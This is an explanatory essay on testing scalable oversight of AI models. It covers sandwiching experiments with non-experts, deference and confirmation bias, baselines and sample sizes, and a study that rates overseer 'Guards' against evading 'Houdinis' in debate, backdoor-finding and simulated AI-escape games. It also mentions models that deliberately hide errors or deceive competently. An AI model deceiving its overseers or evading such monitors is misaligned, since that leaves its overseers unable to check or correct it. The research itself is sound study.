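The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in when judging the output of a model more capable than any expert. The aim is a procedure that works the first time, without experts marking the results. For the literature review, an evaluator with no training in the field would judge the 50 claims with the model's help, and specialists would then mark the same claims. If a specialist told her beforehand which trials to distrust, the test would partly measure the specialist's knowledge.

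### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. The non-experts could chat with the model, a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, and participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. For each task, four people answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then 100 others without it.

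| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person using the model scored about ten points above the model's best score on its own, which closed roughly 40% of the gap to the experts on each task. But the assistance also made people overconfident on MMLU. When the four people's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, their answer was right only 81% of the time.

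The researchers recruited five people for each task and excluded one from each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help and so didn't count as non-experts. The design arguably required this, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. That feedback wouldn't be available for questions whose answers are unknown.

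### Answering what you know and trusting the model for the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts to see where the gain had come from. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. This is the opposite of what we might expect if people had succeeded by cross-examining the chatbot.

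Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. If a person knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, and the model is right with probability $m$ on the rest, this strategy has an accuracy of

$$k+(1-k)\,m$$

A rough check using the published scores shows that the whole gain on MMLU could have arisen without anyone spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who scores 57.2% alone could know 43% of the answers and guess the others. If she instead takes the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, she scores $0.43+0.57\times0.572\approx76\%$, almost exactly what people achieved with the model. This doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since the model may have done worse on the questions they found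 hard. The link with long conversations is also ambiguous, because people probably talked longer about harder questions.

Such a strategy provides little oversight of a more capable model. The evaluator catches errors only on questions she could have answered herself, and these questions become rarer as the work gets harder.

The QuALITY result is more convincing. Nobody could have known the answers in advance, and conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. People reported asking the chatbot for quotations and then looking them up in the story. Similarly, evaluators in the fact-checking study benefited from evidence without a verdict.

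### When people did worse than the model they questioned

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

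People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. Afterwards, those who had only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its direct answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options, a one-turn debate, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%. The researchers found no significant overall advantage for the debates over chatting alone.

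The extended version of the study gives enough detail to split the results by whether the model's direct answer was right. Where it was wrong, people's final answers were right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have been right about 82% of the time where the model was right. So in every 100 questions, they corrected about nine of the model's wrong answers and got about 13 wrong that the model had got right.

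In 20 of the 72 rescues, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

The one-turn debates did help where the model's direct answer was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss where it was right. They hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

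### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The preliminary participants had spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For the main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, in contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. The procedure for each question was:

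1. The participant gave a probability for each option.
2. She read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They were right on 75% of the questions.
3. She gave new probabilities.
4. She researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI chatbots, and gave her final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received research guidance, a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, the guidance for a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral included looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

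The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer without any research. The study had 90% power to detect a gain of about eight points, but its estimate is more precise than that suggests. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the effect of guidance on these questions from about three points worse to one point better.

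The researchers recruited participants in two waves. Guidance significantly lowered accuracy in the first wave (72% with guidance, 74% without) but made no significant difference in the second (75% with, 74% without). Participants in the second wave had clearer instructions and earned $15 extra for most right answers. Either change might explain the difference between the waves, but the comparison was exploratory, so the difference might also be due to chance.

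Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many wrote that they had trusted the AI more because they found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

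Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the research was unlikely to expose an error, and the same is true of questioning. If a participant's research would expose one in ten of GPT-4's errors and never cast doubt on a right answer, a participant who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence in the answer only from 75% to 77%.

The guidance probably didn't make errors much easier to find. Experts examined it for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, 55% were.

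Confirmation bias may have caused the problem, but this is less certain. The study didn't randomly assign anyone to research the questions before seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't separate bias from the difficulty of finding errors in an unfamiliar field. Asking evaluators to research first would test this, and would be easy to add to most procedures.

Recchia and colleagues conclude that their null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple forms of help on two-option questions with lay judges, and didn't test stronger procedures such as debate over several rounds. Expert judges or easier material might also produce less bias.

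### The comparisons a fair test needs

If a developer compares assisted people only with unassisted people, almost any help from a capable model will look successful. In the preliminary experiment, talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, although people would have done better by copying its answers. A fair test therefore compares the full procedure with several simpler ones:

| Comparison | Explanation for a good result that it tests |
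|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | She could have judged the work without help. |
| Model alone | The model's answers were good, and people added nothing. |
| Simple deference | She used the model's answer whenever she didn't know her own. |
| Consultancy | One side's argument would have helped as much. |

The developer can calculate the result of simple deference without recruiting more people. She takes each person's first answer where that person's confidence in it is above a threshold, and the model's answer everywhere else. She should set the threshold in advance.

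Whether debate beats consultancy also depends on how the consultant's answer is chosen. In many debate experiments, including the one on COVID-19, researchers assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it actually prefers. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and judges believe whatever the consultant argues. Judges will score 50% with assigned consultancy and 75% with open consultancy. A debate procedure that scores 70% will therefore beat assigned consultancy by 20 points but lose to open consultancy by five. Assigned consultancy is useful for studying how well judges resist bad arguments, but open consultancy is closer to what a developer would use without debate.

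Elasky and colleagues, whose judges were AIs, used open consultancy for this reason. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight procedure had outperformed open consultancy.

Overall accuracy can hide large differences in how many errors a procedure catches. If the model is right on 75 of 100 questions, these three procedures all have an accuracy of 75%:

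| Procedure | Accuracy where the model is right | Accuracy where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 100% | 0% |
| Procedure A | 90% | 30% |
| Procedure B | 85% | 45% |

Procedure B catches the most errors, which matters especially in training. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

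Separate scores also let the developer estimate what will happen as the model improves. If the model becomes right 95% of the time and the scores in the table stay the same, procedure B's overall accuracy will be 83%, compared with 95% for accepting every answer. It will still catch 45% of the errors, but it will reject far more right answers than wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The scores may change, because a better model's remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

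### How many judgements to collect

Small differences in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. To compare accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent judgements. For 80% and 85%, this gives

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.1275)}{0.05^2}\approx 900$$

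Scoring wrong answers separately requires even more data. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors that people catch, each group must judge about 350 wrong answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, each group must judge about 1,400 answers in total to see that many wrong ones.

These figures also assume that every judgement is independent. If each person judges $m$ items and each person's results are correlated by $\rho$, the developer has to multiply the sample by $1+(m-1)\rho$, the same correction as for evaluators who share working conditions. With 48 items per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.35, so 900 judgements become about 3,000, which requires 63 people per group. With four items per person, about 1,035 judgements would be enough, but they would require 259 people per group.

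Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few questions. In the main study by Recchia and colleagues, the standard deviation between questions was about three times that between people, on a log-odds scale. The study collected more than 5,000 judgements, but only 12 of its questions had a wrong answer from GPT-4. Even a precise measurement of how people handled those 12 errors might not apply to another 12. Giving both groups the same questions makes their comparison fairer, but the developer still needs to test a wide range of errors before applying the result elsewhere.

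### Testing where nobody knows the answer

Testing an oversight procedure requires questions with known answers, but the procedure is meant for questions without them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a basic difficulty because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the work that scalable oversight is for. Sandwiching avoids this problem by giving non-experts questions that are too hard for them but not for experts. The developer then has to assume that the procedure will work equally well when experts supervise a model that knows more than they do.

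That assumption could fail in several ways. The more capable model may make different kinds of errors or deliberately hide its errors. The experts may also trust it too readily because it has been right so often. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing this by showing judges the model's answer before the procedure begins, so that they start with the same bias.

The developer can look for warning signs by testing the procedure at several levels of difficulty. Suppose it beats open consultancy by 12 points on the easiest third of the questions, 7 on the middle third and 2 on the hardest. The developer would be unwise to expect any benefit on even harder questions. A steady advantage would be more encouraging, though it could still disappear on questions harder than those tested.

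A developer can continue some checks on tasks without known answers. An expert may be able to plant an error in a long proof or research plan even if nobody can confirm that the rest is correct, and the developer can measure how often evaluators find it. The developer can also track how often evaluators check a critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, that rate fell sharply in both pairings where critiques didn't help. Neither check establishes that a verdict is right, since planted errors may be easier to find than real ones and a careful evaluator can still be mistaken.

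### Forecasting oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap between the overseer and the model grows. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each gets a rating on the Elo scale used in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

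$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and if it is 400 points behind it wins 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game, so the researchers compared them with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

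They then had AI models play four more complex games, including debate, in which the judge was the Guard and the debaters were Houdinis. The debaters argued for assigned answers over three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, capability made little difference to either rating.

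Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each step is easier than supervising the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Houdini's general rating is 800 points above the Guard's, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Oversight then succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 33% with four equal steps and 27% with eight. Adding steps helps only up to a point, and if the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

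For a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate with the best number of steps was 51.7% for debate. The other games did much worse:

- 13.5% for Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent.
- 10.0% for finding backdoors in code.
- 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape.

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above guessing.

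The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the experiments had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points. To reach a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that skill would not level off. They also assumed that the steps of nested oversight succeed or fail independently, although a flaw that one overseer misses could affect all the later steps.

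The measurements have other limitations. The researchers prompted models to deceive rather than training them to, and no people served as judges. Chatbot Arena ratings may partly reflect how much users like a model's answers rather than how capable it is. The numbers are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a real procedure is safe. A developer could still use the method by testing several pairs of overseers and models and checking whether oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap widens.
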